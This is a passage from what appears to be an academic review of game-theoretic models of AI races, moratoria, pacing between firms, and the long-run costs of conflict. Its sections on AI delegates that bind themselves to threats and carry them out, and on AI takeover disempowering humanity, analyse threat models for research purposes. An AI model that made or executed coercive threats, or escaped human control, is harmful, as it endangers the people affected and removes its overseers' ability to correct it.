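Which row of the table describes the real world depends on how the leadership in Washington and Beijing weighs losing control against losing the race. Roussel and colleagues argue that governments increasingly see loss of control as harmful, citing open letters from researchers, opinion polls of Americans, and the AI safety institutes that several countries have set up, beginning with Britain's in November 2023. None of this evidence measures how either leadership weighs the two risks. The paper shows that a moratorium could be rational for a selfish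 state, but not that it is rational for the United States or China.

### How much shared danger is enough?

In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, RAND researchers Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) model two countries that each choose whether to develop AGI at a normal pace or accelerate by putting less effort into reducing risk. The country that gets AGI first receives *A* and the other receives *B*. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the careful country's chance falls to *x*. Both countries lose *c* if either accelerates, even if the careful one finishes first.

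When the other country is careful, accelerating is worthwhile if

(0.5 − *x*) × (*A* − *B*) > *c*.

The left side is the extra chance of being first multiplied by the gain from being first. If *A* is 100, *B* is 20 and *x* is 0.25, the left side is 0.25 × 80 = 20. When the shared cost is 10, two careful countries get 60 each, but either could get 70 by accelerating alone, so both accelerate and get 50 each. When the shared cost is 30, a country that accelerates alone gets only 50, so two careful countries have no reason to change.

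Even then, mutual acceleration remains an equilibrium. A country whose rival is accelerating will suffer the shared loss of 30 whatever it does, so it does better to race and gain 30 than to hold back and gain 10. This is true however large the shared loss becomes, because the game assumes that one reckless country creates all the danger. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that the game would change if two racers were more dangerous than one. In the example, a second racer would have to add more than 20 to the shared loss before holding back became the better reply.

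They also consider a race with many rounds, where AGI may arrive in any round. Until it does, the countries earn interim returns from ordinary progress in AI. These returns can make cooperation stable even if the shared cost is too low to do so in the single-round game. With a shared cost of 10, a country would gain 10 on average by accelerating alone if AGI arrived. If there is a 90 per cent chance that AGI does not arrive in a given round, steady development has to earn only about 1.1 more per round than accelerating alone to offset that gain. If the chance is 50 per cent, it has to earn 10 more.

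That condition may be hard to meet. It requires a country to earn more from ordinary AI progress by being careful than by pulling ahead, and companies often make money by releasing a better model sooner. A threat can help, with both countries agreeing to be careful until one accelerates and to race permanently after that. If AGI is far enough away, this works as long as mutual caution brings better interim returns than a mutual race. Each country must also be able to see what the other is doing, so Abraham and colleagues treat verification as central.

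In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Root (2026) is more pessimistic about repetition. He starts with a single-round prisoner's dilemma between the United States and China, in which cooperation would produce the most economic growth but each side does better by sabotaging the other. He then adds AGI-enabled "wonder weapons", repeated play and the possibility of preemptive strikes, and each addition strengthens the incentive to compete.

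Root finds cooperation plausible only when he includes dangers that both countries share. These are misuse of AI, AI systems with the wrong goals, and the spread of dangerous systems to others, and the risk from them accumulates over time. He has nonproliferation in mind, which two rivals might support while still competing. Both RAND papers therefore make restraint depend on a danger that hurts the winner as well as the loser. But a shared danger is not enough if each government expects it to come no matter what that government does.

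### Choosing a speed and changing it later

In September 2026, after Dario Amodei had called for AI companies to pace the frontier, the economists Fudenberg and Koh asked whether profit-seeking firms would ever do so without a government forcing them. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can each choose any speed from 0 (a complete pause) to 1 (full speed) and change it at any moment. A firm's capability is the total of its past progress, and the more capable firm sets the frontier.

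In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the safety threshold is the level of AI capability that safety research and institutions can handle at a given time. It rises at a constant speed between 0 and 1, whatever the firms do. There is no danger while the frontier is at or below the threshold. Once the frontier is above it, a disaster can happen at any time, at a rate called the hazard, which can rise as the frontier moves further ahead. Pausing does not remove the danger immediately, because the risky systems already exist. The danger lasts until the threshold catches up with the frontier.

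A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits. Until then, a firm's profit grows with its own capability at a rate α and shrinks with its rival's at a lower rate β. If both advance at full speed, each firm's profit grows at α − β.

Fudenberg and Koh compare two strategies. Under the racing strategy, a firm always develops at full speed. Under the pacing strategy, two tied firms race up to the safety threshold and then advance only as fast as the threshold rises. If they start slightly above it, they pause until the threshold catches up. If one firm is behind, it races, and the leader chooses the best time to slow down and let it catch up.

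In a simple case, the hazard above the threshold is a constant *h*. Let the threshold move at a speed of 0.5, the discount rate (how quickly future profits lose value) be 0.3 and α − β be 0.2, and let each firm start with a profit of 1 per year. Two firms that pace along the threshold face no hazard, and their profits grow at 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 a year. The value of pacing to each firm is

1 / (0.3 − 0.1) = 5.

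If both race, their profits grow at 0.2, but a disaster may end them. The value of racing to each is

1 / (0.3 − 0.2 + *h*).

This is 6.67 if *h* is 0.05 and 4 if *h* is 0.15. Two firms facing a hazard of 0.05 would therefore both prefer to race, although that means roughly a 5 per cent chance of disaster every year. They count only their own lost profits, not the harm to everyone else. Fudenberg and Koh note that firms that cared about that harm would find it easier to hold back.

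These figures compare each firm's payoff when both race with its payoff when both pace. They alone do not show which equilibrium will occur, because a firm controls only its own speed. To address that question, Fudenberg and Koh find two cutoffs. If safety moves at speed *g*, the lower cutoff is (1 − *g*) × (α − β) and the upper is (1 − *g*) × α.

| Hazard | Result in general | In the example |
|---|---|---|
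| Below the lower cutoff | Racing is an equilibrium, and permanent pacing is impossible | *h* below 0.1 |
| Between the cutoffs | Racing and pacing are both equilibria | *h* from 0.1 to 0.5 × α |
| Above the upper cutoff | Pacing is an equilibrium, and always racing is not | *h* above 0.5 × α |

(If the hazard varies, they replace it with the constant hazard that would make racing from the threshold equally valuable.)

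A hazard of 0.05 falls in the top row, so the firms race. The result at 0.15 depends on α, which can't be inferred from the joint payoffs. If α is 0.4 and β is 0.2, the upper cutoff is 0.2 and both equilibria are possible. If α is 0.25 and β is 0.05, the upper cutoff is 0.125 and always racing is not an equilibrium. Mutual racing is worth 4 and mutual pacing 5 in both cases. But when α and β are high, a firm gains more from its own progress and is hurt more by its rival's, so it loses more by slowing down alone.

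Where both equilibria are possible, a firm cannot bring about the better one alone. Fudenberg and Koh give an example in which a leader slows to a safe speed until a rival that always races has caught up. The leader's payoff is 0.3396, about 1.5 per cent less than the 0.3448 it would have got by racing immediately, which is enough to make a profit-maximising leader race.

Restraint is easiest to achieve before AI has moved far beyond what safety research can handle. If the frontier is above the threshold, a pause stops profits from growing while the danger continues. With a hazard of 0.15, two tied firms in the example would wait for safety to catch up only if it took less than about a year. If it took longer, they would do better by racing, even though both would have preferred to pace if they had started at the threshold.

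Faster safety research makes pacing more attractive, because firms can then grow quickly without taking risks. In the example with a hazard of 0.05, raising the speed of safety research from 0.5 to 0.8 increases the value of pacing from 5 to 7.14. This is more than the 6.67 from racing, and pacing becomes an equilibrium.

In the model so far, each firm can see the other's capabilities immediately. In practice, a firm may have a much better system in its laboratory than the one it sells. Fudenberg and Koh therefore add a delay before a firm deploys a new system and its rival learns about it. A firm that secretly speeds up can build a lead during this delay, and the rival's response comes too late to remove it.

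When *h* is 0.15, α is 0.4 and β is 0.2, pacing is worth 5. With a delay of one year, secretly racing is worth 4.37, so neither firm cheats. With a delay of five years, it is worth 5.41, and pacing breaks down. The longest delay at which pacing holds is about 3.1 years. That number means little outside this example, but it is important that longer delays make secret racing more attractive. A firm could gain by promising to reveal its internal progress, for instance to an outside evaluator working inside the company, because its rival would then have less reason to race.

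Such openness matters only when the hazard is intermediate. Below the lower cutoff, no amount of it will make the firms pace. Above the upper cutoff, they can pace even with a long delay, because the danger alone discourages racing.

### Does it help to know what a rival can do?

Information about rivals can raise the risk in Armstrong and colleagues' 2013 model, while openness helps the firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model. Part of the explanation for this apparent conflict is that more information is not always harmful, even in a race where each side chooses its safety level only once. In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2024) changed one assumption in the 2013 model by letting luck play a part, so the team with the highest score is no longer certain to win. Decisiveness is their term for the extent to which a small lead settles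 the race.

If two countries learn each other's capabilities and find that they are far apart, the laggard has little to gain by cutting corners and the leader can be careful. If they find that they are close, both cut corners to get ahead. When races are very decisive and enmity is high, the danger from close races is greater, so public information is riskier than private information. When luck matters more, cutting corners brings less reward, and public information is safer. In one simulation with an enmity of 0.9, this switch happens at a decisiveness of 6, where a performance lead of 0.1 gives a 65 per cent chance of winning.

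Emery-Xu and colleagues use the early nuclear programmes to illustrate decisiveness. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb would need ranged from a pound to 44 tons. Nobody knew how much extra effort would help, and physicists were still publishing important results. By 1942 the route to a bomb was much clearer. The United States greatly increased its spending and later went ahead with the first test, although the physicist Edward Teller still worried that it might ignite the atmosphere, which calculations had shown to be very unlikely. But the United States had also entered the war in December 1941, which would have been a reason to hurry anyway.

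Their examples of information are also open to more than one reading. After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in 1957, the United States could see that its rival was ahead and sped up its own satellite programme. This fits the warning about close races with public information. In the missile race, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev claimed that his factories were "turning out missiles like sausages", but kept the real numbers secret. American officials believed they were far behind and built quickly. By 1961 they knew the United States had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had 4, yet the United States had more than 1,000 by 1965. If fear of being behind had been the main cause, the build-up should have slowed once officials learned they were ahead.

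Whether rivals race also depends on what they learn about each other and whether they can respond. In the 2013 model of Armstrong and colleagues, a team learns how capable its rival is and then chooses its safety level once. If the two are almost equal, a small cut in safety could win the race, and the rival has no later chance to respond. Equally capable rivals therefore take no precautions at all. In Fudenberg and Koh's later model, each firm keeps watching what the other does. A firm that speeds up will soon have its rival racing beside it, so it gains less by breaking away, and equally capable rivals can advance together in complete safety.

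Under a transparency scheme, an inspector who reports that a company has kept to an agreed speed helps its rival to hold back, but one who reports that the company is only a few weeks ahead may encourage the rival to sprint. Inspectors would find it difficult to report one without the other, because measuring a company's speed usually means measuring its capabilities. The risk of a sprint is lower if the rivals expect to keep observing and responding to each other for a long time, and higher near the end of a race.

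### What the models leave out

Most of these models assume that safety and speed conflict. Miles Brundage points out that customers may prefer reliable systems, which would weaken this assumption. If precautions also made AI more useful, firms would have less reason to skip them. Caution may also be less effective in reality than in these models. A pause removes all the danger in Roussel and colleagues' model, as does staying below the threshold in Fudenberg and Koh's. Someone who thinks superintelligence would still be dangerous after a long pause will see less value in a temporary pause, though perhaps more in a permanent ban.

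In the model of Roussel and colleagues, the assumed 15 per cent risk determines both how dangerous racing is and how much speed a state gains by racing. If the risk rises to 30 per cent, equally capable states can agree to pause once the harm from losing control is above 0.6, instead of 1.6. But a state would pause while its rival races only if the harm were above 21, instead of 8.9, because it would now fall much further behind. Keeping the risk at 15 per cent and doubling the model's technological uncertainty would lower the two thresholds to about 0.8 and 2.2. Nobody knows the right values, so the model cannot show how close the world is to a stable moratorium.

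The models also differ in an important assumption about what one side can achieve by slowing down alone. In the RAND model by Abraham and colleagues, one side cannot reduce the danger by slowing down once its rival has accelerated. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the danger depends on the frontier, so a leader that slows down makes everyone safer while it remains in front. This difference helps explain why a high enough danger rules out permanent racing in Fudenberg and Koh's model but never in the RAND model.

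The 2013 model also counts only the winner's precautions. Emery-Xu and colleagues consider what happens if the loser can cause a disaster too, for example by carrying out risky tests before the race ends. The race then becomes more dangerous, because each state bears all of the delay from its own precautions but gets only part of the benefit. Each state chooses half the safety level it would choose if only the winner's mattered, provided that neither knows its capability, enmity is 1 and both contribute equally to overall safety. The exception is a race so mild that both would have been completely safe anyway.

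In Fudenberg and Koh's model, safety research moves at the same speed whether the firms race or pause. This leaves out one of the main arguments over pacing. If a pause let companies move researchers from building AI to making it safe, safety research would catch up sooner and pacing would be more attractive than it is in the model. If safety researchers needed the newest models for their work, or if slower growth left less money for it, a pause would slow safety research too.

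Most of the simpler models leave out bargaining, so a rival in them may race even though it would have accepted a deal. A leader might offer its rival something in return for holding back. In *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022), for example, a laggard gives up one kind of technology in exchange for the leader's discoveries in others. Such a deal can sometimes last without outside enforcement, because both sides lose by breaking it. Most of the simpler models also leave out war, so they do not account for the chance that a laggard attacks instead of cutting corners.

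All of these models have either two main rivals or a set of similar teams, and treat each rival or team as a single decision-maker. A real government answers to voters or party factions, and the companies in its country compete with one another. Roussel and colleagues point out that a president facing an election may prefer a policy that is bad for the country in the long run. They also expect a pause to be harder to sustain with more countries in the race.

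Finally, Abraham and colleagues assume that both governments agree on how great the danger is. Suppose instead that, in their example, one government puts the shared cost at 30 and the other at 10. The government that sees less danger will accelerate whatever its rival does. The more worried government, if it knows this, will accelerate too, because holding back would only reduce its chance of being first.

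## Would less conflict make the long-run future better?

Models of AI races include only what the rivals would win or lose, but a conflict between today's governments could also affect people born centuries from now in four ways. It could kill everyone, leave one group permanently in charge, waste resources that nobody can replace, or lead AI systems to carry out terrible threats. These are separate reasons to want less conflict, and they rest on different assumptions.

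### Four ways that conflict could do lasting damage

A war could kill everyone or leave too few survivors to rebuild. In 2020 the philosopher Toby Ord put the chance that nuclear war would destroy humanity's long-term potential within a century at about 1 in 1,000. New weapons developed with AI could raise that chance.

The value of survival also depends on what would happen without us. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill points out that this part of the universe might not stay empty. If people died out but most other mammals survived, he thinks another species would more likely than not build a civilisation eventually. If none did, he gives about even odds that aliens would settle here. With both chances at 50 per cent, the region stays empty in only a quarter of cases. Someone who expects those other civilisations to be as good as ours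 should then value preventing extinction about 75 per cent less than if extinction would leave the region empty.

The winner of a conflict could also impose its values on everyone else and make them permanent. This lock-in requires a winner that can dominate the world and stay in power. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) mentions another possibility, in which bottlenecks slow AI progress and competitors soon catch up with the leader. Avoiding lock-in by a winner improves the future only if the alternative is better than a future shaped by the winner's values, and people who favour a victory by democracies would dispute that it is.

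Fighting wastes resources too, but most of that waste is temporary. A war that destroyed half the world's wealth would be a disaster for the people who lived through it, but an economy growing at 3 per cent a year would make up the loss in about 23 years. Waste matters in the very long run only if it continues, for example if rivals settle space and spend a fifth of their resources on weapons for as long as they exist.

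Threats are a less familiar danger. *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence* (Clifton, 2020) sets out a research agenda on what could go wrong when powerful AI systems, or people relying on them, bargain. An AI acting for one government might threaten something another government cares about, and carry out the threat if it doesn't get its way. This could affect the long-run future only if AI systems can bind themselves to such threats and their owners are willing to let them. Clifton expects the losses from failed bargaining to grow as the parties become more capable.

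A remedy for one of the four may make another worse. Clifton notes that, at first sight, conflict would be less likely once a single actor was completely dominant. But that actor would also be in the best position to lock in its values.

### Drexler's argument from abundance

Rivals have less reason to fight over resources if there will soon be far more to go round. Drexler (2018) used this point to argue for cooperation in *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, a talk to an effective altruism conference. His word "Paretotopian" comes from the Pareto improvement, a change that makes at least one person better off and nobody worse off. A Paretotopian future would leave almost everyone much better off than today.

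Suppose two parties hold 1 unit of resources each. If the total grows by half, to 3 units, and one party takes 90 per cent, the other is left with 0.3 units, less than it started with. If the total grows a thousandfold, to 2,000 units, a party that gets only 10 per cent still has 200 units, 200 times what it started with.

The greedy party's reasoning changes as well. Drexler assumes, for illustration, that the value of resources rises with their logarithm, so every doubling adds the same amount of value. After thousandfold growth, the possible results for one party are:

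- Sharing equally gives it 1,000 units, worth ln 1,000 = 6.91.
- Taking everything gives it 2,000 units, worth ln 2,000 = 7.60.
- Trying to take everything and failing leaves it with its original 1 unit, worth ln 1 = 0.

Drexler gave no probabilities, so these numbers only illustrate his argument. If an attempt to win everything fails with probability *q*, it is worth (1 − *q*) × 7.60 on average, which is less than the 6.91 from sharing once *q* is above 9.1 per cent. So a government that thought it had an 80 per cent chance of winning everything would still do better by sharing.

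The result is very different for a party whose value is linear in resources, meaning that twice as much is always twice as good. Sharing is worth 1,000 to it and taking everything is worth 2,000, so trying to take everything is better than sharing unless the risk of failure is above about 50 per cent. The table shows the highest risk at which the attempt is still better than sharing.

| Growth in total resources | Logarithmic value | Linear value |
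|---|---|---|
| By half | 63% | 75% |
| A thousandfold | 9.1% | 50% |
| A millionfold | 4.8% | 50% |

A party with logarithmic value becomes more cautious as resources grow, while a party with linear value will gamble on even odds however much there is to share. With a 60 per cent chance of victory, the linear party would fight rather than accept an even split unless it expected the war to destroy more than a sixth of the prize. Drexler's argument therefore depends heavily on what the people in charge want resources for. Someone who wants a long and comfortable life can get almost all of it from half of 2,000 units, but someone who wants to fill as many planets as possible with happy people would get only about half of what the full amount could provide.

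The 9.1 per cent figure also depends on sharing being safe. If there is a 20 per cent chance that the other side will break the deal and leave its partner with 1 unit, sharing is worth only 0.8 × 6.91 = 5.53. Trying to take everything is then the better choice if the risk of failure is below 27 per cent. Abundance gives both sides more to lose from a war, but it does not make a leader's promise more credible.

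In *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, a 2024 essay with the same title as the talk, Drexler adds that leaders must face the whole expansion as a single decision. Suppose instead that the growth arrives in ten doublings, slightly more than a thousandfold in total, and that leaders look only one doubling ahead. At each step, sharing doubles a party's holdings, taking everything quadruples them, and a failed attempt to take everything leaves them unchanged. Even if value is logarithmic in holdings, trying to take everything is then the better choice whenever the risk of failure is below 50 per cent. So the argument works best if AI makes growth very fast, or if leaders are unusually farsighted.

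Some of what governments want does not grow with the economy. Drexler accepts that people who care about status will compare themselves with others, though he thinks universal wealth would soften this. He finds the desire for power over other people a harder problem. If a government mainly wants a larger share than its rival, thousandfold growth does not help, because half of 2,000 units is the same share as half of 2. Rendall and colleagues mention abundance as a possible source of peace, but also cite a forthcoming paper in which Jens Jørund Tyssedal argues that AI cannot end scarcity.

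On security, Drexler says that defensive systems could protect even a poorer party, so one side's wealth need not threaten the other, but that this needs more investigation. Security probably matters more than the arithmetic, because a laggard that feared conquest would have little use for a promise of 1,000 units.

### Compromise between parties that always want more

Parties with linear values can still gain from a deal if they want different things. In *Gains from Trade through Compromise*, Tomasik (2013) imagines a contest between deep ecologists, who want to preserve wild ecosystems, and animal welfarists, who want to end the suffering of wild animals even if most habitats disappear. Each side has a 50 per cent chance of controlling the first AGI. Winning is worth 100 and losing is worth 0, so fighting has an expected value of 50 for each side.

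Tomasik then describes a possible settlement in which the welfarists remove the insects that the ecologists care about least, but keep the large animals and preserve some of every species. If each side considers this 60 per cent as good as total victory, both get 60 for certain instead of a gamble with an expected value of 50. Both sides gain because the settlement satisfies each side's strongest wishes first.

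That explanation relies on diminishing returns, but Tomasik has another that works without them. He imagines one faction that wants stars, to power simulations of happy minds, and another that wants planets, to turn their iron into paperclips. To put numbers on his idea, suppose there are 100 stars and 100 planets. The first faction values each star at 3 and each planet at 1, and the second values each star at 1 and each planet at 3. Winning everything is worth 400 to either faction, so a 50% chance of winning everything is worth 200. If the first faction takes all the stars and the second takes all the planets, each gets 300, which is better than the gamble even if neither is averse to risk.

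But if both factions value every star and planet equally, and nothing can serve both their purposes, half of everything is worth 200, the same as the gamble. Tomasik concedes this in a footnote, using the example of one faction that wants only paperclips and another that wants only staples. The only benefit of a deal is then avoiding the losses from a war. Some parties would prefer the gamble. For example, if a faction valued a brain by the square of its size, half of all matter would make a brain worth a quarter as much as the largest possible one, while an even chance of getting all the matter would be worth half as much. Tomasik thinks such values are rare.

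However, linear values may become more common as people get richer. In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse note that most wishes are cheap to satisfy, so a very rich person may be left with only the few for which more resources are always better. They ask whether trade between moral views could produce a future nearly as good as possible, even if only a minority of people are trying to bring it about.

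In MacAskill and Moorhouse's most hopeful example, different groups divide the universe. Most people might be content with a pleasant and fairly familiar society spread across the Milky Way. A smaller group of utilitarians, who want the greatest total happiness, could have all the other reachable galaxies. Each group would get a future close to the best it could imagine. Groups might also share the same resources by creating what MacAskill and Moorhouse call hybrid goods. If one group values bliss and another values wisdom, they could agree on a society whose members have plenty of both.

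They are much less hopeful about trade between people with linear views who each have a very specific idea of the best use of matter. Two people who want to devote everything to worship, but of different gods, have little to offer each other. Either of them could make a better bargain with an environmentalist. A similar doubt applies to Tomasik's example of stars and planets, because a civilisation that could turn any kind of matter into whatever it wanted would have less reason to trade one kind for another.

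If people with linear views gain little from trade, each group can achieve only about as much as its own resources allow. MacAskill and Moorhouse's rough guess is that if one person in 1,000 has altruistic preferences, ten in 1,000 might have them among people whose preferences are roughly linear. People with other aims would still own most of the universe.

One reason to bargain early is that many people, while still fairly poor, would accept a deal that gave them comfort and security and left distant galaxies to others. Once they are rich, they may want the galaxies too. MacAskill used to put the expected value of the future, if humanity survives, at less than 1 per cent of what it could be. He raised his estimate to between 5 and 10 per cent because of arguments like this.

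### Threats made by AI delegates

A trade leaves both parties better off than they would have been without each other, but a threat does not. In an example from MacAskill and Moorhouse, Bob cares about animals and Alice does not, so Alice can demand resources from Bob by threatening to mistreat large numbers of animals. Whether Bob gives in or refuses, he will probably think the world is worse than if Alice had never existed.

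Human threats often fail because the person making them would rather back down than carry them out. An AI delegate could make its threats credible by locking itself or a successor into a course of action. Clifton compares this with the game of chicken, in which two drivers head straight for each other. In his version, a driver who swerves alone gets −1 and the other gets 1, while if they crash, each gets −10. A driver who visibly throws out the steering wheel forces the other to swerve, so both have a reason to do it first, but they crash if they do it at the same moment.

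The Center on Long-Term Risk gives an example in which two AI systems are bargaining over a resource, and each can lock a successor into demanding 60 per cent of it. Because each needs time to verify what the other has done, both may lock in the demand before either finds out, and then no division can satisfy both.

Two AI systems can come into conflict even if both do exactly what their owners want, because the owners may be hostile to each other. Torges (2021), in *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict*, argues that aligning AI systems, which means giving them the goals their developers intend, does not adequately address the risk of catastrophic bargaining failure between them.

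Even rare threats could do great damage to the future. Suppose 99 per cent of resources produce something good, with each percentage point worth 1, and the remaining 1 per cent goes into carrying out threats. If each unit of deliberate harm counts 50 times as much as a unit of good, the total is 99 − 50 = 49, so about half the value is lost. If it counts more than 99 times as much, the future is worse than nothing. People who think suffering matters far more than happiness will find these weights reasonable, while others may see no reason to go much above 1.

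One proposal for making failed bargaining less destructive is simulated conflict, in which two rivals agree to accept the result of a trusted simulation instead of fighting. In the earlier bargaining example, two equal rivals could expect 40 each from fighting, but they would get 50 each on average from the simulation. Clifton uses the idea to show that rivals need not go to war even over a prize that can't be divided.

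Another idea is a surrogate goal. A government could design its AI delegate to care slightly more about something harmless, such as the survival of a meaningless data file, than about the things the government values. An extortionist would then do best to threaten the file, and nobody would suffer if it carried out the threat. The delegate has to make the same concessions it would have made without the surrogate goal, or the other side will have reason to object.

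The Center on Long-Term Risk calls such schemes safe Pareto improvements, because they should leave every party better off whatever its original bargaining strategy. But parties may make bolder demands once they know that a failed negotiation will harm them less. Their opponents will foresee this and refuse to take part unless they can check how the other side would have bargained without the scheme. Developers might also rule the option out by accident. For example, a strict ban on an AI changing its values without human approval would prevent it from adopting a surrogate goal if a war had left nobody to approve it.

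All of this is still theory. MacAskill and Moorhouse say they have not studied threats closely and that little public research exists, partly because writing about threats may give people the idea of making them. They also doubt that rivals could easily agree on a legal system that reliably prevented extortion.

### Could an agreement lock in something worse?

A settlement between rivals might preserve bad values as effectively as a victory would. MacAskill explains how a dominant power could make a constitution permanent. It would train an AGI to understand and enforce the constitution, then make all military and police robots obey that AGI. It would keep copies of the AGI in several places so that no accident could destroy them all, and periodically reload the original to check that later versions had not drifted. Two countries could enforce a treaty in the same way if each could verify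 the other's military and police systems.

An AI-enforced treaty could solve the commitment problem that makes preventive war attractive, because the leading side could not go back on its word. It could also bind people for ever to terms their ancestors chose in a hurry. MacAskill thinks some AI-enforced treaties would probably benefit both sides by avoiding war, but adds that they need not last indefinitely. However, if the lagging side expects to be helpless when a treaty expires, the original reason to attack comes back.

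A worldwide agreement could also make tyranny easier, because someone must have the power to enforce it. MacAskill expects most new beings after AGI to be artificial. A tyrant who could choose their preferences could make them loyal, and so might not need secret police. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, the economist Robin Hanson objects to creating a central power that could hold back change and limit competition between values. He also doubts that any lock-in would last forever, because he expects even a power that dominated Earth to face alien competitors in roughly a billion years.

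Leaving values to compete freely has its own dangers. In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Assadi argues that competition can push the world in a direction that almost nobody would have chosen, as he believes happened with the rise of agriculture. He finds three things that could in principle prevent this: a world government, strong coordination between many parties, or a strong advantage for defence. Only the last does not need a central authority, but it could also protect tyrants, because a country that nobody can invade can keep its rulers and their values indefinitely.

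LawAI's *Liberalism Forever* (2026) instead proposes agreeing on institutions and leaving outcomes open. It argues that liberal societies are good at discovering better futures that nobody could have planned. For example, nobody in the nineteenth century could have imagined that a coal miner's successors would include ultrasound technicians. But this record may not continue after AI can do most work. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that liberal values may have spread because they helped industrial economies succeed, an advantage that could disappear once human labour has no economic value.

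The number of parties also affects how much harm an agreement can do. Suppose that any one group has a 10 per cent chance of holding the values that a good future needs. If the groups' chances are independent, the chance that at least one group in power holds those values rises from 10 per cent with a single winner to 19 per cent with two groups and 65 per cent with ten. The real gain would be smaller, since powerful people in different countries may want much the same things. MacAskill and Moorhouse make the underlying point without these numbers, and list concentrated power among the main obstacles to reaching a good future through trade.

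In *Moral public goods are a big deal*, Forethought tentatively makes a related case for spreading power. Many people care somewhat about things like ending factory farming, but care more about their own comfort. For example, a unit spent on ending factory farming might be worth 0.2 to every party, while a unit a party spends on itself is worth 1 to that party and nothing to the others. If two parties each contribute a unit to ending factory farming, each gets 0.4, which is less than the 1 it would get by spending on itself, so they have no reason to agree to contribute. If ten parties do the same, each gets 2, so all of them gain from the agreement. A treaty between two governments could therefore keep the peace without producing this benefit.

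Having more parties is not enough if the majority can forbid what the rest value most. Forethought's *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?* compares this with laws against psychedelic drugs, which someone who values only pleasure might see as a ban on the best goods money can buy. An agreement that let each group use its own share of resources as it chose would reduce this problem, but it would also allow cruelty unless it banned some uses outright.

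### Delay and escaped AI

Some forms of cooperation would slow AI down, and delay harms people. Matthew Barnett, who writes online as MatthewJBar, gives the example of a cancer patient who dies because somebody prevented the development of a cure. Because the patient dies, Barnett rejects the idea that they have merely missed a benefit.

The strength of this objection depends on whose lives count. Suppose that 1 per cent of people die each year of things that advanced AI would have cured. If only people alive today matter, a one-year delay is worthwhile if it lowers the chance that AI kills everyone by more than about 1 percentage point. If the future could last a million years and every year counts equally, the delay loses only a millionth of the total, so a far smaller reduction in risk would justify it. Barnett doubts that most people care that much about the distant future. If he is right,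 that may explain why voters would resist a long pause, though it wouldn't settle what they ought to value.

The objection doesn't apply to cooperation that leaves the pace of AI unchanged, such as a promise between countries not to attack each other's data centres. A war could also delay cures much longer than a treaty to slow AI would.

Peace between governments might also achieve little if people lose control of the AI anyway. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance of a catastrophic war and, if war is avoided, a 50 per cent chance that people keep control. The chance of avoiding both disasters is 0.9 × 0.5 = 45 per cent. Halving the risk of war raises this to 47.5 per cent, a gain of 2.5 points. If control were certain, the gain would be 5 points. In this example, the risk of losing control halves the benefit of reducing the risk of war, which weakens the case for peace but does not defeat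 it.

Peace would improve the odds more if it also made AI safer. Rivals who trust each other have less reason to skip precautions, so the same agreement might raise the chance of keeping control of AI from 50 to 60 per cent. Together with the lower risk of war, that would bring the total to 57 per cent. But a treaty that ended threats of attack while both sides kept building as fast as they could might not reduce the danger of losing control.

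MacAskill argues that people who think it is hopeless to judge which civilisations are better should also worry less about an AI takeover. AI systems that disempowered or killed humanity would probably build their own civilisation, and this would be a long-term disaster only if that civilisation were worse than ours. He suspects that most of his readers believe it would be, but he sees no strong reason to be confident about that while refusing to compare an American-led future with a Chinese-led one.

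### When does a policy actually reduce conflict?

Someone can accept that conflict makes the future worse and still reject a particular treaty. Suppose that a catastrophic war would be a loss of 100 units of value and permanent tyranny a loss of 80. A treaty that lowers the chance of war from 4 to 2 per cent and raises the chance of tyranny from 5 to 6 per cent prevents an expected loss of 2 and adds one of 0.8, so it does more good than harm. If it lowered the chance of war only to 3.5 per cent, with the same increase in the chance of tyranny, it would prevent an expected loss of only 0.5 and do more harm than good, even though war would be just as bad.

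Estimates of what a policy achieves are usually much weaker than the arguments about why conflict is bad. In the Center on Long-Term Risk's *A Lower Bound on the Importance of Promoting Cooperation*, Tomasik tried to calculate the value of promoting cooperation, but warned that his settings were "so noisy and arbitrary" that nobody should compare the result with ordinary measures of charity. He still considers cooperation a good cause because most value systems could expect to gain from it. That is a reason to look for policies that reduce conflict, but it does little to identify them.

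Transparency is an example of a policy whose effect can be difficult to predict. A country that watches its rival closely will probably notice if the rival starts to build a doomsday device, so openness can stop some dangerous commitments in time. But Clifton points out that drivers in a game of chicken have less reason to throw out the steering wheel if nobody can see them do it. Openness therefore also makes threats more useful to whoever commits first.

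Drexler's proposal has a similar difficulty. In his 2018 talk, he wanted researchers to work out policies for an age of abundance and discuss them through unofficial diplomacy, so that draft agreements would be ready when officials saw how fast AI was changing the world. But officials will not plan to share thousandfold growth until they believe in it, and once they do, they will also know how much the winner of a race could own.

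## What is the case for winning or deterring instead?

Not everyone who expects AI to make the world vastly richer agrees with Drexler that rivals should share the gains. Some writers think that a larger prize makes it more important who wins, so they want the United States, or a coalition of democracies, to win outright. Others think trying to win is too dangerous but have little faith in agreements, so they would use threats to stop anyone from winning.

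### Why a democracy might try to win

Aschenbrenner's 2024 essays presented the race as a matter of survival. He argued that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive economic and military advantage, that China was still in contention, and that "the free world's very survival will be at stake". Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who oppose racing, identify four assumptions behind this view:

- AGI is technically possible soon.
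- A country that controls AGI while its competitors do not can dominate them.
- Every other country's security and prosperity depend on who gets that power.
- At least one rival is already racing or probably will.

Anyone who accepts all four cannot treat holding back as the safe choice, because it may let an authoritarian government win. Countries often recover from ordinary defeats, but a regime with superintelligence might stay in power indefinitely.

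In response to the worry about accidents, supporters of racing argue that slowing AI could slow safety work too, because safety researchers need powerful models to study and future models may do much of the research themselves. They also argue that a leader with a comfortable margin has time to stop and take care. If the United States were 24 months ahead, it could spend six months on extra safety work and still be well in front, but with a three-month lead the same work would put it behind. In the 2013 model by Armstrong and colleagues, the leader likewise takes more precautions the further ahead it is. And if AGI could cure diseases, every year of delay would mean more deaths.

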